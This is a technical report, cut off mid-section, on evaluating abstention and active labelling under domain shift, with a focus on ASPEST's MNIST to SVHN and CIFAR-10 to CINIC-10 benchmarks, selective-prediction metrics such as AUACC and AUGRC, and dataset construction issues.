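# Benchmarks for abstention and labelling under domain shift: MNIST to SVHN, CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, FMoW-WILDS and Amazon-WILDS

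## Domain shift, abstention and labelling, and how they are scored

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a product review, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and its developers usually measure its accuracy on other examples from the same collection. In use, the inputs often differ from those examples, as when a model trained on older satellite images is applied to newer ones, or a model trained on some customers' reviews has to rate reviews by other customers. The data used for training are the source domain, and the different data the model is later applied to are the target domain. Accuracy is usually lower on the target domain, sometimes much lower, and developers can't measure the drop directly without labels from that domain.

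A person can help a model cope with domain shift in two ways. In selective prediction, or abstention, the model answers only when its confidence is high enough, and a human handles the rest. In active learning, an algorithm selects some unlabelled target examples, a human labels them, and the developers retrain the model on them. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) combines the two into one problem, active selective prediction. Given a source-trained model, an unlabelled target test set and a budget of M labels, the goal is to make the model's answers as accurate and as numerous as possible. This report covers four of the six datasets used in the paper's experiments: MNIST to SVHN, CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, FMoW-WILDS and Amazon-WILDS.

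### What can shift

The joint probability of input x and label y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between the source and target domains.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, a harbour in winter light may look unlike every harbour in the training set, but its correct label is still "harbour".

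Under label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), does not. Suppose 90% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a fever. If one patient in ten has flu, a patient with a fever has flu with probability one third. In an epidemic where half the patients have flu, that probability rises to 82%. The model's old probabilities are now wrong, even though fever is as common among flu patients as before. A developer who knows the new class frequencies can correct the probabilities without retraining by multiplying each one by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

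Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, one reviewer writes "does the job" and gives four stars, while another writes the same words and gives three. Label shift can также change P(y|x), as in the fever example, so the term "concept shift" is most useful for changes that class frequencies cannot explain. Labels from the target domain can help here, but a better reading of the text does not.

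Real datasets usually mix these kinds of shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark suite that contains the satellite and review datasets, therefore classifies shifts by which domains appear in training and testing. It treats all data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution over inputs and labels. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from training. In subpopulation shift, the test domains all appear in training, but in different proportions. These categories don't specify which factor of P(x, y) changes. For example, a new reviewer can bring new products, a different mix of ratings and a different idea of what four stars means.

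### Confidence far from the training data

Covariate shift can undermine abstention, even though it looks like the mildest of the three because the correct answer for any given input doesn't change. Training fits a model's probabilities to the correct answers only where source examples are dense. For other inputs, the model still outputs a probability, but it does so by extrapolating.

A logistic model shows how a classifier can be overconfident on shifted data. It computes a weighted sum s of the input's features and reports 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as the probability of one class. If s lies between −3 and 3 for every source example, the reported probabilities lie between about 5% and 95%. A target input with s = 10 gets 99.995%, even though no source example had s above 3. Deep networks are more complicated, but Chen and colleagues cite several earlier measurements of the same overconfidence. An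 operator must then either accept many wrong answers or raise the confidence threshold until the model answers almost nothing.

Active learning has the same problem because the usual rules for choosing which examples to label depend on the same confidence. An algorithm may choose the inputs with the lowest top probability, the smallest margin between the two most probable classes, or the highest entropy (the most evenly spread probabilities). All of these rules miss errors the model makes with high confidence. Other algorithms choose for diversity, which spreads the labels over the whole target set but uses some on inputs the model already handles well.

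There is field evidence that higher accuracy does not always come with better confidence estimates under drift. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) followed ten Android malware classifiers through 30 months of new apps, with fresh labels every month. At all four monthly labelling budgets tested, the method with the highest F1 score (which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are right) was not the one whose confidence ranked its errors best. For most classifiers, abstaining on the least confident cases lowered the F1 score on the rest. Malware authors adapt to the detectors, so this setting is harsher than covariate shift alone, and F1 penalises a system for setting aside correct detections in a way that accuracy does not. I would not assume the effect is the same size for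 photographs, but the finding that accuracy and confidence quality can differ matters for what follows.

Recalibration usually does little to improve abstention. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence, but abstention depends only on how inputs are ranked by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that the common recalibration methods, which stretch or squeeze the confidence scale, rarely change this ranking. In an extreme case from Herzog and colleagues, a model that gives every prediction a confidence equal to its average accuracy on a test set has no measured calibration error on that set, but its confidence scores can't be used to separate its errors from its correct predictions.

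### From a threshold to a curve

A selective classifier consists of a classifier f, a confidence score g and a threshold τ:

- if g(x) ≥ τ, answer f(x);
- if g(x) < τ, defer to a human.

The most common choice of g is softmax response, the model's largest class probability. A deep ensemble averages each class's probability over several networks and takes the largest average.

Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. After active learning, Chen and colleagues exclude the M labelled examples from both figures, so answers supplied by humans don't raise a method's scores. This exclusion also makes coverage understate the human work. On n target inputs, people handle M + (1 − coverage)(n − M). With 26,000 images, a budget of 1,000 labels and 90% coverage afterwards, people handle 3,500 images, but coverage reflects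 only the 2,500 on which the model abstains.

Lowering τ raises coverage and usually lowers selective accuracy, so a single pair of numbers says little about a method. Chen and colleagues use three summaries:

- accuracy at a target coverage: the highest selective accuracy at any threshold that keeps coverage at or above the target;
- coverage at a target accuracy: the largest coverage at any threshold that keeps selective accuracy at or above the target;
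- AUACC, the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage, from 0 to 1. Higher is better.

The targets have to vary with the difficulty of the dataset, and for that reason they make AUACC their main score.

None of the three scores measures whether an operator could have found the right threshold. Computing them requires target labels, which a deployer mostly lacks. A threshold that gives 95% accuracy on source data may give far less on the target, so a method can have an excellent curve while its operator uses a poor threshold.

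### Ten inputs

Suppose a model answers ten target inputs. Sorted from highest to lowest confidence, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold past one input at a time gives the whole curve.

| Inputs answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
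| Selective accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 80% | 83% | 71% | 75% | 67% | 60% |

Accuracy is 60% at full coverage and 83% at 60% coverage, which is the largest coverage that meets a target accuracy of at least 80%. Accuracy does not change smoothly with coverage. It is 75% with four answers, which is below the target, and above the target again with six.

The trapezoid rule estimates the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. Accuracy is undefined at zero coverage because there are no answers, so Chen and colleagues set it to 1. Half the first value (1), half the last (0.60) and all nine values between them add up to 8.31, and multiplying by the step of 0.1 gives an AUACC of 0.83.

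Rabanser and Papernot set the accuracy at zero coverage to 0, which would turn this 0.83 into 0.78. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts the curve at one answered input and divides by the shorter width, which gives 0.81. These differences become negligible on a test set of thousands, because they affect only the very start of the curve. The range of coverage matters for test sets of any size. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a reproduction study, examined a published area score that was reported without its coverage range. For a model with 63% accuracy, a perfect ranking leaves an area of about 0.08 between the curve and 100% accuracy if the curve runs to full coverage, and about 0.01 if it stops at 73.7% coverage. Comparing area scores from different papers therefore requires checking their coverage ranges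 first.

The next table shows the answers rearranged, with the most confident first. R is a right answer and W is a wrong one. The last column, AUROC, measures only the ranking. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence. For order A, that is 20 of 24 pairs.

| Order | Accuracy, full coverage | Accuracy at 60% coverage or more | Coverage at 80% accuracy or more | AUACC | AUROC |
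|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: RRRWRRWRWW | 60% | 83% | 60% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B: RRRRRRWWWW | 60% | 100% | 70% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| C: WRRRRRWRWW | 60% | 83% | 60% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| D: RRRWWWWRWR | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Orders A, B and C contain the same six right and four wrong answers. Perfect ordering raises the area from 0.83 to 0.91. Moving one error from fourth place to first lowers it from 0.83 to 0.65, although this makes no difference to anyone who runs the system at 60% coverage.

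Higher accuracy can also raise AUACC without any improvement in the ranking. Suppose retraining turns the last answer in A from wrong to right. AUACC rises slightly to 0.84, but AUROC falls to 0.67 because a right answer now ranks below all the remaining errors. Now suppose a model is right on 90% of inputs and assigns its confidence at random. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes in defining its baseline that random order gives the same expected accuracy at every coverage, so this model's expected AUACC is about 0.91. That equals the AUACC of order B, the best possible ranking for a model with 60% accuracy.

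### Objections to area scores

Chen and colleagues plot accuracy among accepted answers, while much of the literature plots the error rate among them, called the selective risk. The area under the selective-risk curve is AURC. If both areas are computed with the same conventions, AUACC equals 1 − AURC, so criticism of one also applies to the other.

The oldest criticism of the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which Rabanser and Papernot trace to work from 2019, is that it depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on how well its confidence score ranks predictions. They therefore compare each curve with the best one the model's accuracy allows. A model with overall accuracy a can at best keep selective accuracy at 1 until coverage reaches a. Beyond that it has to accept errors, and selective accuracy equals a divided by coverage. The area under this ideal curve is a(1 − ln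 a). Chen and colleagues report that an MNIST-trained network gets 24.68% of SVHN right, which gives a maximum area of 0.59. No confidence score can raise that network above this maximum, so any method that reaches 0.8 there has changed the predictions.

One fix is to report only the distance to the ideal curve, known as excess AURC, but this distance still depends on accuracy. With random confidence, it is −a ln a for a model with accuracy a, which gives 0.31 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, even though the two rankings are equally uninformative. Besides misranking, Rabanser and Papernot attribute the distance to label noise, a model too weak for the task, chance in a finite test set, and a remainder that includes distribution shift.

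A second objection is that the area weights errors unequally. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point out that an error near the top of the ranking lowers the accuracy at almost every coverage, so the area counts it repeatedly. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that in the limit of a large test set, an error whose confidence exceeds that of a share G of all inputs has weight −ln(1 − G). The average weight is 1. An error in the middle of the ranking has weight 0.69, one at the edge of the top 1% has 4.6, and one at the edge of the top 0.1% has 6.9.

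With weights this steep, the worse system can get the better area. For example, order D has lower accuracy than C, a lower AUROC, and worse results at both targets, yet it has the higher AUACC, only because C's one confident error comes first. Traub and colleagues built a similar example from twenty predictions, then found a real case on CIFAR-10, where a network with higher accuracy and better-ranked confidence had a worse AURC than another network. The more accurate network made 446 errors, and the first four accounted for much of the damage to its AURC. The images behind such confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the score may partly reflect mistakes in the test set, a concern for any benchmark with noisy labels.

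Their replacement, AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve), counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs instead of a share of accepted ones. An error's weight then falls in a straight line from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and the area depends on accuracy a and AUROC alone:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Lower scores are better. Order A scores 0.12, C 0.15 and D 0.22, so the better system again gets the better score. To test how much the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by both measures. The top three changed on five of the six datasets, and resampling the test sets 500 times indicated that chance in the test data did not explain the changes.

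Later authors have not all followed them. Zhou and colleagues keep AURC and study how to estimate it; their finite-sample estimates are biased in general, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Herzog and colleagues considered AUGRC but chose excess AURC as their main ranking measure because of its steep weights. In malware detection, no analyst will review a confident error, so they want such errors to count heavily. Across their systems the two measures ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a correlation that high still allows neighbouring methods to swap places at the top, where papers claim improvements. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) identifies a limit of AUGRC. By the formula above, two confidence scores for the same classifier share a, so AUGRC must order them exactly as AUROC does and provides no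 independent check.

I think the answer to this dispute depends on the intended use. Someone who will run a system at 20% coverage has reason to care a lot about its most confident errors. The case for flatter weights seems stronger to me when the goal is to compare methods in general, on test sets with some wrong labels.

Neither kind of area shows how much harm the errors do or how the system performs at the operating point people will use. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and hence the same AURC, while the errors of one do more harm. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy that leads at 50 to 70% coverage but trails at 80%, so it can score best on area and still be the wrong choice for a clinic that needs 80%. A paper that reports AUACC on a shifted benchmark therefore also needs to report at least the accuracy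 at full coverage and the result at a stated target. If labelling raises both AUACC and accuracy, AUACC alone doesn't show whether the model has become better at detecting its own errors.

### The four benchmarks

All four benchmarks pair a source domain with a target domain. Researchers have the target labels, so they can score both abstention and labelling. MNIST to SVHN and CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 each join existing image collections. FMoW-WILDS splits one large collection by year and region, and Amazon-WILDS splits another by reviewer.

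| Benchmark | Input | Label | What changes from source to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | image of a digit | the digit, 0 to 9 | handwriting gives way to photographed house numbers |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | small colour photograph | one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle | the collection that supplies the photographs |
| FMoW-WILDS | satellite image | land use | the year, and the mix of world regions |
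| Amazon-WILDS | text of a product review | star rating | the reviewer |

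## MNIST to SVHN: from handwritten digits to house numbers

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographed ones. The datasets were not designed as a pair. Researchers in domain adaptation, which studies how to carry a model from one domain to another, paired them later because the ten classes are the same but the images look very different.

### Where the images come from

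MNIST was created in response to a domain shift. In the early 1990s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a training set of digits written by Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high-school students. The students' digits were much harder to read, and systems with under 1% error on the census digits had about 10% error on them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that Burges, Cortes and LeCun mixed the two sources and split them again into MNIST's training and test sets.

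Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the procedure, whose exact details nobody had kept. MNIST's makers put the digits of 250 students into the training set and those of the other 250 into the test set, then filled each set up to 60,000 with census digits. They scaled every digit to fit a 20×20-pixel box and placed it in a 28×28 greyscale image, with its centre of mass in the middle. The standard test set keeps 10,000 of the 60,000 test images. Nearly half of those come from 48 census employees, whose clean writing leads to few errors.

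This processing makes MNIST very uniform, and networks trained on it depend on that uniformity. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left the average digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the standard test set.

SVHN came from an effort to read house numbers in Google's street-level photographs and so improve its maps. Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, ran a detector over photographs from urban areas in various countries. They set its threshold low to catch unusual signs, and 99% of the patches that people checked were false alarms. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, screened the patches, drew a box around each digit and typed in its value. This produced 73,257 digits for training, 26,032 for testing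 and 531,131 easier ones as extra training data.

The benchmark uses the cropped version of SVHN, with one labelled digit per image. Netzer and colleagues widened each digit's box into a square and rescaled it to 32×32 pixels. This keeps tall, narrow digits from looking squashed, but it also takes in whatever is beside them, including what are described on the dataset's Hugging Face page as "distracting digits". An image of the 5 in 152, for example, may show parts of the 1 and the 2. The original digits were between 9 and 403 pixels tall, with a median of 28, so the smallest are badly blurred after enlargement.

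According to a copy of the official dataset page at DagsHub, SVHN stores the digit 0 as label 10, while MNIST uses label 0. Anyone who combines the two datasets without converting the labels will count every correctly read zero as an error.

### What changes between them

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | handwritten | mostly printed, in many fonts |
| Colour | white strokes on black, in shades of grey | any colours, light on dark or dark on light |
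| Background | empty | walls, signs, shadows |
| Position and size | alone, centred, with a margin | filling the crop, often with neighbours |
| Image quality | sharp and evenly scaled | blur, glare, odd angles |

The class frequencies also differ. MNIST is close to balanced, but low digits are common in SVHN because house numbering usually starts from 1 on each street.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
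|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST training set, share | 9.9% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 10.2% | 9.7% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| SVHN test set, images | 1,744 | 5,099 | 4,149 | 2,882 | 2,523 | 2,384 | 1,977 | 2,019 | 1,660 | 1,595 |
| SVHN test set, share | 6.7% | 19.6% | 15.9% | 11.1% | 9.7% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 6.4% | 6.1% |

Always answering "1" gives 19.6% accuracy on the SVHN test set, which makes it a more useful baseline than random guessing, at 10%.

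The backgrounds in SVHN images probably make the digits harder to read than the colour does. Netzer and colleagues trained on greyscale versions of the images and still reached 90.6% on the test set. Converting the images to pure black and white, a common step in reading scanned documents, typically failed to separate the digit from its surroundings, and one set of features designed for black-and-white images reached only 63.3%.

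An experiment in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) comes close to isolating the effect of the background. It places each MNIST digit over a patch of a colour photograph and inverts the photograph's colours wherever the digit has ink. The handwriting is unchanged and a person can still read it easily, but a network trained on plain MNIST performs poorly because neither the strokes nor the background has a constant brightness any more.

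### Why this direction is the harder one

Domain adaptation usually starts with labelled source images and unlabelled target images. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced an influential method for this setting. Their network has three parts:

- a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers;
- a label predictor, which guesses the digit from those numbers;
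- a domain classifier, which guesses from the same numbers whether the image is from the source or the target.

The domain classifier learns to distinguish source images from target images by their features, while the feature extractor learns to produce features that prevent this. A "gradient reversal layer" between them allows both to be trained at once with ordinary backpropagation. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so the feature extractor is updated in the direction that increases the domain classifier's error. If this works, source and target images produce the same distribution of features. Under covariate shift, a label predictor that is accurate on the source should then also be accurate on the target.

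*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* describes transfer between MNIST and SVHN as harder in one direction than the other, because SVHN is more diverse. A network trained on SVHN has to learn to recognise light and dark digits in many fonts against cluttered backgrounds, so a single high-contrast MNIST digit on a plain background is easy for it. A network trained on MNIST can use much cruder rules, such as treating every bright pixel as ink, which fail on SVHN's photographs.

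The theory behind the method does not predict this asymmetry. Ganin and Lempitsky motivate it with a bound on the target error:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + C

Here d measures how well classifiers of a given type can separate the two domains, and C does not depend on which classifier is used. For a fixed set of features, d is the same in both directions. The source error is lower on MNIST than on SVHN, so that term makes the bound lower for MNIST to SVHN, the direction that turned out harder. The bound does not account for the features being learned in training, and training on MNIST does little to encourage features that still work when the background changes.

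Adapting to SVHN is much easier from a more varied source. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* also tests a source of about 500,000 digit images rendered from Windows fonts, with varied positions, colours, angles and blur. Adapting from these images closed almost 80% of the gap between training on the source alone and training on labelled SVHN images. The largest remaining difference between the rendered images and SVHN was the structured clutter in SVHN's backgrounds.

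Some later work, such as *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017), tested only the easier direction, SVHN to MNIST. That paper still calls the task challenging and reports that CoGAN, a rival method that trains linked image generators for the two domains, did not converge on this pair. *Class Distribution Alignment for Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2020) covers both directions and compares its method with nine earlier ones. It describes MNIST to SVHN as harder than moving between MNIST and USPS, a set of handwritten postal-code digits. It uses SVHN's training set as the target domain, whereas Chen and colleagues use the test set, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

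Different class frequencies also limit methods that match features. Suppose the features match perfectly and the label predictor is right on all of MNIST. It then predicts each digit as often on SVHN as on MNIST, so it answers "1" on 11.2% of SVHN images when 19.6% of them are 1s. Summing the shortfalls for every digit that is more common in SVHN shows that at least 15.3% of its answers there must be wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) develops a general version of this kind of argument and tests it on MNIST, SVHN and USPS. With domain-adversarial training, target accuracy peaked and then gradually fell, even as source accuracy kept rising.

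Chen and colleagues also found adaptation unreliable on this pair. Adding domain-adversarial training to their method raised AUACC from 96.62% to 97.03% with 500 labels, but lowered it by more than four points with 100 labels.

### The set-up in ASPEST

Chen and colleagues train on MNIST's training set and measure source accuracy on its test set. They resize the images to 32×32 pixels and convert them to three-channel (RGB) colour. The classifier is a small convolutional network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The target is the SVHN test set of 26,032 images, and a budget of 1,000 labels covers 3.8% of it.

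The conversion makes the formats compatible but hardly brings the domains closer. Resizing enlarges the 20-pixel box around an MNIST digit to about 23 pixels, while an SVHN digit typically fills the full height of its 32-pixel crop. If the conversion copies the grey values into all three colour channels, as is usual, the channels never differ during training. The network's first layer then receives the same training signal for each channel, so the differences between the channels' weights stay at their random starting values, which makes the network's response to colour partly arbitrary.

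The network's accuracy is 99.40% on MNIST but 24.68% on SVHN, only five points above always answering "1". Abstention alone cannot solve this, because the network reaches 90% accuracy only by abstaining on almost all of the SVHN images.

The paper describes MNIST as having "in total 5,500 training images and 1,000 test images", apparently by mistake, since the dataset has 60,000 and 10,000. The paper's figures could be averages per digit, with a training set of 55,000 after 5,000 images are set aside for validation. Older tutorial code for TensorFlow, the software that Chen and colleagues used, split MNIST this way. Dropping a zero from 55,000 and 10,000 would also produce the paper's figures.

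The reported accuracy also suggests that the training set was large. Yadav and Bottou measured an error of 0.82% for a variant of LeNet-5, a classic digit-reading network, trained on all 60,000 images. An error of 0.60% after training on fewer than a tenth as many images would be surprising, even with a newer design. The slip probably doesn't affect the results, but anyone repeating the experiment should use the full dataset.

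### Wrong labels and unreadable digits

Label errors in MNIST are too rare to matter here. At least four of its labels are known to be wrong, and people can read essentially all of its digits. Even a few dozen errors would change the measured source accuracy by only a fraction of a point, while accuracy drops by almost 75 points from MNIST to SVHN.

SVHN is less clean than MNIST. Netzer and colleagues estimated human accuracy on its test set at 98.0%, with some of them reading the cropped digits at their original resolution. Most of the mistakes came from blur, very low resolution or confusion between the digit and its background. The estimate does not separate unreadable images from wrong labels, so the remaining 2%, about 520 of the 26,032 test images, is not a label error rate. These images hardly affect the result for a network with 24.68% accuracy, but once a method gets close to 98%,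 a further gain may only reflect agreement with doubtful labels.

Doubtful labels are a bigger problem for active learning than the 2% suggests. Most selection rules pick images on which the model is unsure, and those are often hard for people too. Among the digits that the best 2011 model misread, human accuracy was 82% for those up to 25 pixels tall and 90% for those of 26 to 50 pixels. Chen and colleagues assume that the annotator is always right and take the labels from the dataset. A real annotator would probably make more mistakes on the selected images than on average ones.

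### What the pair can test

MNIST to SVHN is a good stress test because the source model fails so badly that weaknesses in any method that depends on its confidence will show. The test is also quick to repeat. A complete run of ASPEST with 500 labels takes 24 minutes on one type of data-centre graphics processor, compared with 2 hours and 48 minutes for the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS.

MNIST to SVHN is a poor model of deployment. Nobody needs to read house numbers with a network trained only on handwriting, and Google, which needed to read them, collected hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In many real shifts, the hard part is noticing that the data has changed, but here an operator would notice at once, because checking for colour is enough to tell most SVHN images from MNIST ones. An accuracy of 90% per digit, one of the targets in ASPEST, is also too low for reading whole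 house numbers reliably. If errors were independent, a system at that level would read only 73% of three-digit numbers correctly.

MNIST and SVHN also differ in almost every respect, so a failure on this pair does not show which difference caused it. Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*, built a narrower shift inside MNIST by starting from the 200 darkest images and using the brighter ones as the target. Using entropy to choose which images to label beat random choice when there was no shift, but did worse under this one, with accuracy averaging 84.1% over the labelling run, compared with 91.9% for random choice. Because the split was based only on brightness, this result is easier to interpret than a failure on house numbers.

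With 1,000 SVHN labels, ASPEST's accuracy rises to 89.20%, but a network that starts at 24.68% may have little useful knowledge to adapt and may simply be learning to read house numbers from the new labels. Training the same network from random weights on the same SVHN labels, without MNIST, would test this. If it did equally well, the experiment would be ordinary active learning on SVHN, and domain shift would have little to do with the result. The comparisons between methods in ASPEST don't test this, because all of them start from the MNIST-trained network and keep MNIST in the training data.

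Models trained on SVHN have long done well on it. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to House Numbers Digit Classification*, Chintala and LeCun (2012) reached 95.10% with a convolutional network. The pair remains hard because all labelled training data must come from MNIST, a rule that large pretrained models do not fit. A vision-language model trained on images and text from the web has almost certainly seen printed numbers in photographs, and perhaps SVHN itself. House numbers are not a new domain for such a model, so a high score would be evidence of broad training data rather than an ability to cope with unfamiliar inputs.

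## CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10: the same ten classes from another source, with shared images

CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 are much more alike than MNIST and SVHN. Both contain 32×32-pixel colour photographs in the same ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Most of CINIC-10 comes from ImageNet, a large database of labelled web photographs, so the pair can test whether a classifier trained on one source still works on images from another. The rest of CINIC-10 is CIFAR-10 itself, so unless experimenters remove those images, the test data will include images the model was trained on.

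### Why CINIC-10 exists

CIFAR-10, released by Alex Krizhevsky in 2009, has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. It is small enough for quick experiments, and many researchers try a new network on it first. ImageNet is a more demanding test, but its images are large, the version most researchers use has over a million of them, and in 2018 a training run could take several days without a lot of hardware. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) proposes a benchmark between the two.

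"CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10" describes the existing options as unsuitable. CIFAR-100 has only 600 images for each of its 100 classes, which arguably makes it harder than ImageNet. ImageNet-32, a copy of ImageNet shrunk to 32×32 pixels, is harder than the original because shrinking removes so much detail. Another goal was to have training, validation and test sets of equal size, whereas CIFAR-10 has no validation set.

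The last use they listed was studying distribution shift, by measuring how well models trained on CIFAR images do on ImageNet images of the same classes. In the data record, which has the same title as the paper, Crowley, Storkey and colleagues (2018) describe CINIC-10 as a "bridge" between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Mixing images from the two sources makes sense for a general benchmark of medium difficulty, but it complicates experiments on shift, which need to keep the sources separate.

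### How the dataset was put together

The construction had five steps:

1. Darlow and colleagues saved all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images as PNG files and divided them equally among three new sets, with 2,000 images per class in each. All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images went into the new test set, along with 10,000 randomly chosen training images. The remaining 40,000 training images went at random into the new training and validation sets.
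2. They matched ImageNet's categories to the ten classes. ImageNet sorts its photographs into synsets, groups of synonyms that each name one concept, and many of these are narrow. A single breed of dog can have its own synset, for example. Darlow and colleagues listed the relevant synsets and downloaded their images from ImageNet's Fall 2011 release.
3. They shrank each photograph to 32×32 pixels with a box filter, which sets each new pixel to the average of the block of old pixels it replaces. In a 320×320 photograph, each block contains 100 pixels.
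4. They counted the images available for each class. Trucks had the fewest, at 21,939, so they drew 21,000 at random from every class.
5. They distributed these images at random over the three sets, 7,000 per class in each.

CINIC-10 has 270,000 images, 4.5 times as many as CIFAR-10, split into three sets of 90,000. Each set has 9,000 images per class. CIFAR-10 is also balanced, so there is no label shift between the two datasets, unlike between MNIST and SVHN. A classifier that always predicts the same class is 10% accurate on both.

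The ImageNet part is not quite a random sample of the matching categories, because some archives still arrived empty after repeated download attempts, and each failure removed a whole batch of related images. Darlow and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem, since they needed only a subset. It would matter mainly to someone measuring how well a model does on particular kinds of bird or boat.

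### What differs between the photographs

Colour explains little of the difference. Darlow and colleagues plotted histograms of brightness values, pooling the red, green and blue channels, and found very similar distributions for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. This rules out crude differences, such as one collection being much darker than the other. The images could still look different, because a histogram doesn't record where each pixel is.

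CINIC-10 images differ visibly from CIFAR-10 images in framing and content. Darlow and colleagues describe them as noisier and not always cropped and centred on the object. Shrinking a photograph to 32×32 leaves few pixels for a poorly framed object. A dog that takes up a quarter of the photograph's width ends up only 8 pixels wide, and the other 24 columns show something else. The construction steps also don't include cropping to a square, so shrinking a 400×300 photograph squeezes everything in it sideways. Training on CIFAR-10 provides few examples of such small or squeezed objects.

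The classes also differ somewhat. The deer class in CINIC-10 contains cows and goats, so the shift may not be pure covariate shift. CIFAR-10 has no class for cows, so abstaining on one would be sensible, but the benchmark counts "deer" as right and "horse" as wrong. If a human labels the cow, the label is "deer", and retraining on it improves the score on other cows without making the model any better at recognising deer.

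Darlow and colleagues don't report how many such images there are, but the deer class alone cannot explain a large drop. Even if one in five of its ImageNet images showed another animal, that would be only 2% of all the ImageNet images. Other classes may have similar problems on a smaller scale. The better networks trained on CINIC-10 itself misclassify only about 9% of its test set, so most of the images must be recognisable at this size.

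### The shared images

The next table shows where the images in each part of CINIC-10 come from.

| CINIC-10 set | CIFAR-10 training images | CIFAR-10 test images | ImageNet images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20,000 | 0 | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| Validation | 20,000 | 0 | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| Test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 90,000 |

The overlap is not a problem for a model trained on CINIC-10's training set and tested on its test set, because no CIFAR-10 image is in both. Training on CINIC-10 and testing on the original CIFAR-10 test set is also safe, because Darlow and colleagues kept all 10,000 of those test images out of the new training and validation sets.

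If a model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the full CINIC-10 test set, 11.1% of the test images were in its training data, with their labels. Another 11.1% are CIFAR-10 test images, which are new to the model but come from the source domain. Only the remaining 77.8% come from the target domain.

Accuracy on the full test set is therefore a weighted average:

measured accuracy = 1/9 × t + 1/9 × s + 7/9 × a

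Here t is the accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, s the accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images and a the accuracy on the ImageNet images. Under domain shift, a is the accuracy that matters. The average also understates improvements in a. A method that raises a by 9 points and leaves t and s unchanged raises the measured accuracy by only 7 points.

The validation set is worse, because its 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, 22.2% of the total, all come from CIFAR-10's training set. A confidence threshold chosen on it can be much too low. Suppose a threshold appears to give 90% accuracy at 60% coverage, and the model accepts all the images it trained on and gets them right. Those images make up more than a third of its answers, and its accuracy on the rest is only 84%.

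### What the overlap does to ASPEST's figures

Chen and colleagues train a ResNet-20, a small 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10's training set for 200 epochs. Its accuracy is 90.46% on the source, the CIFAR-10 test set, and 71.05% on the target, a subset of 30,000 images from the CINIC-10 test set. The apparent drop is 19.4 points.

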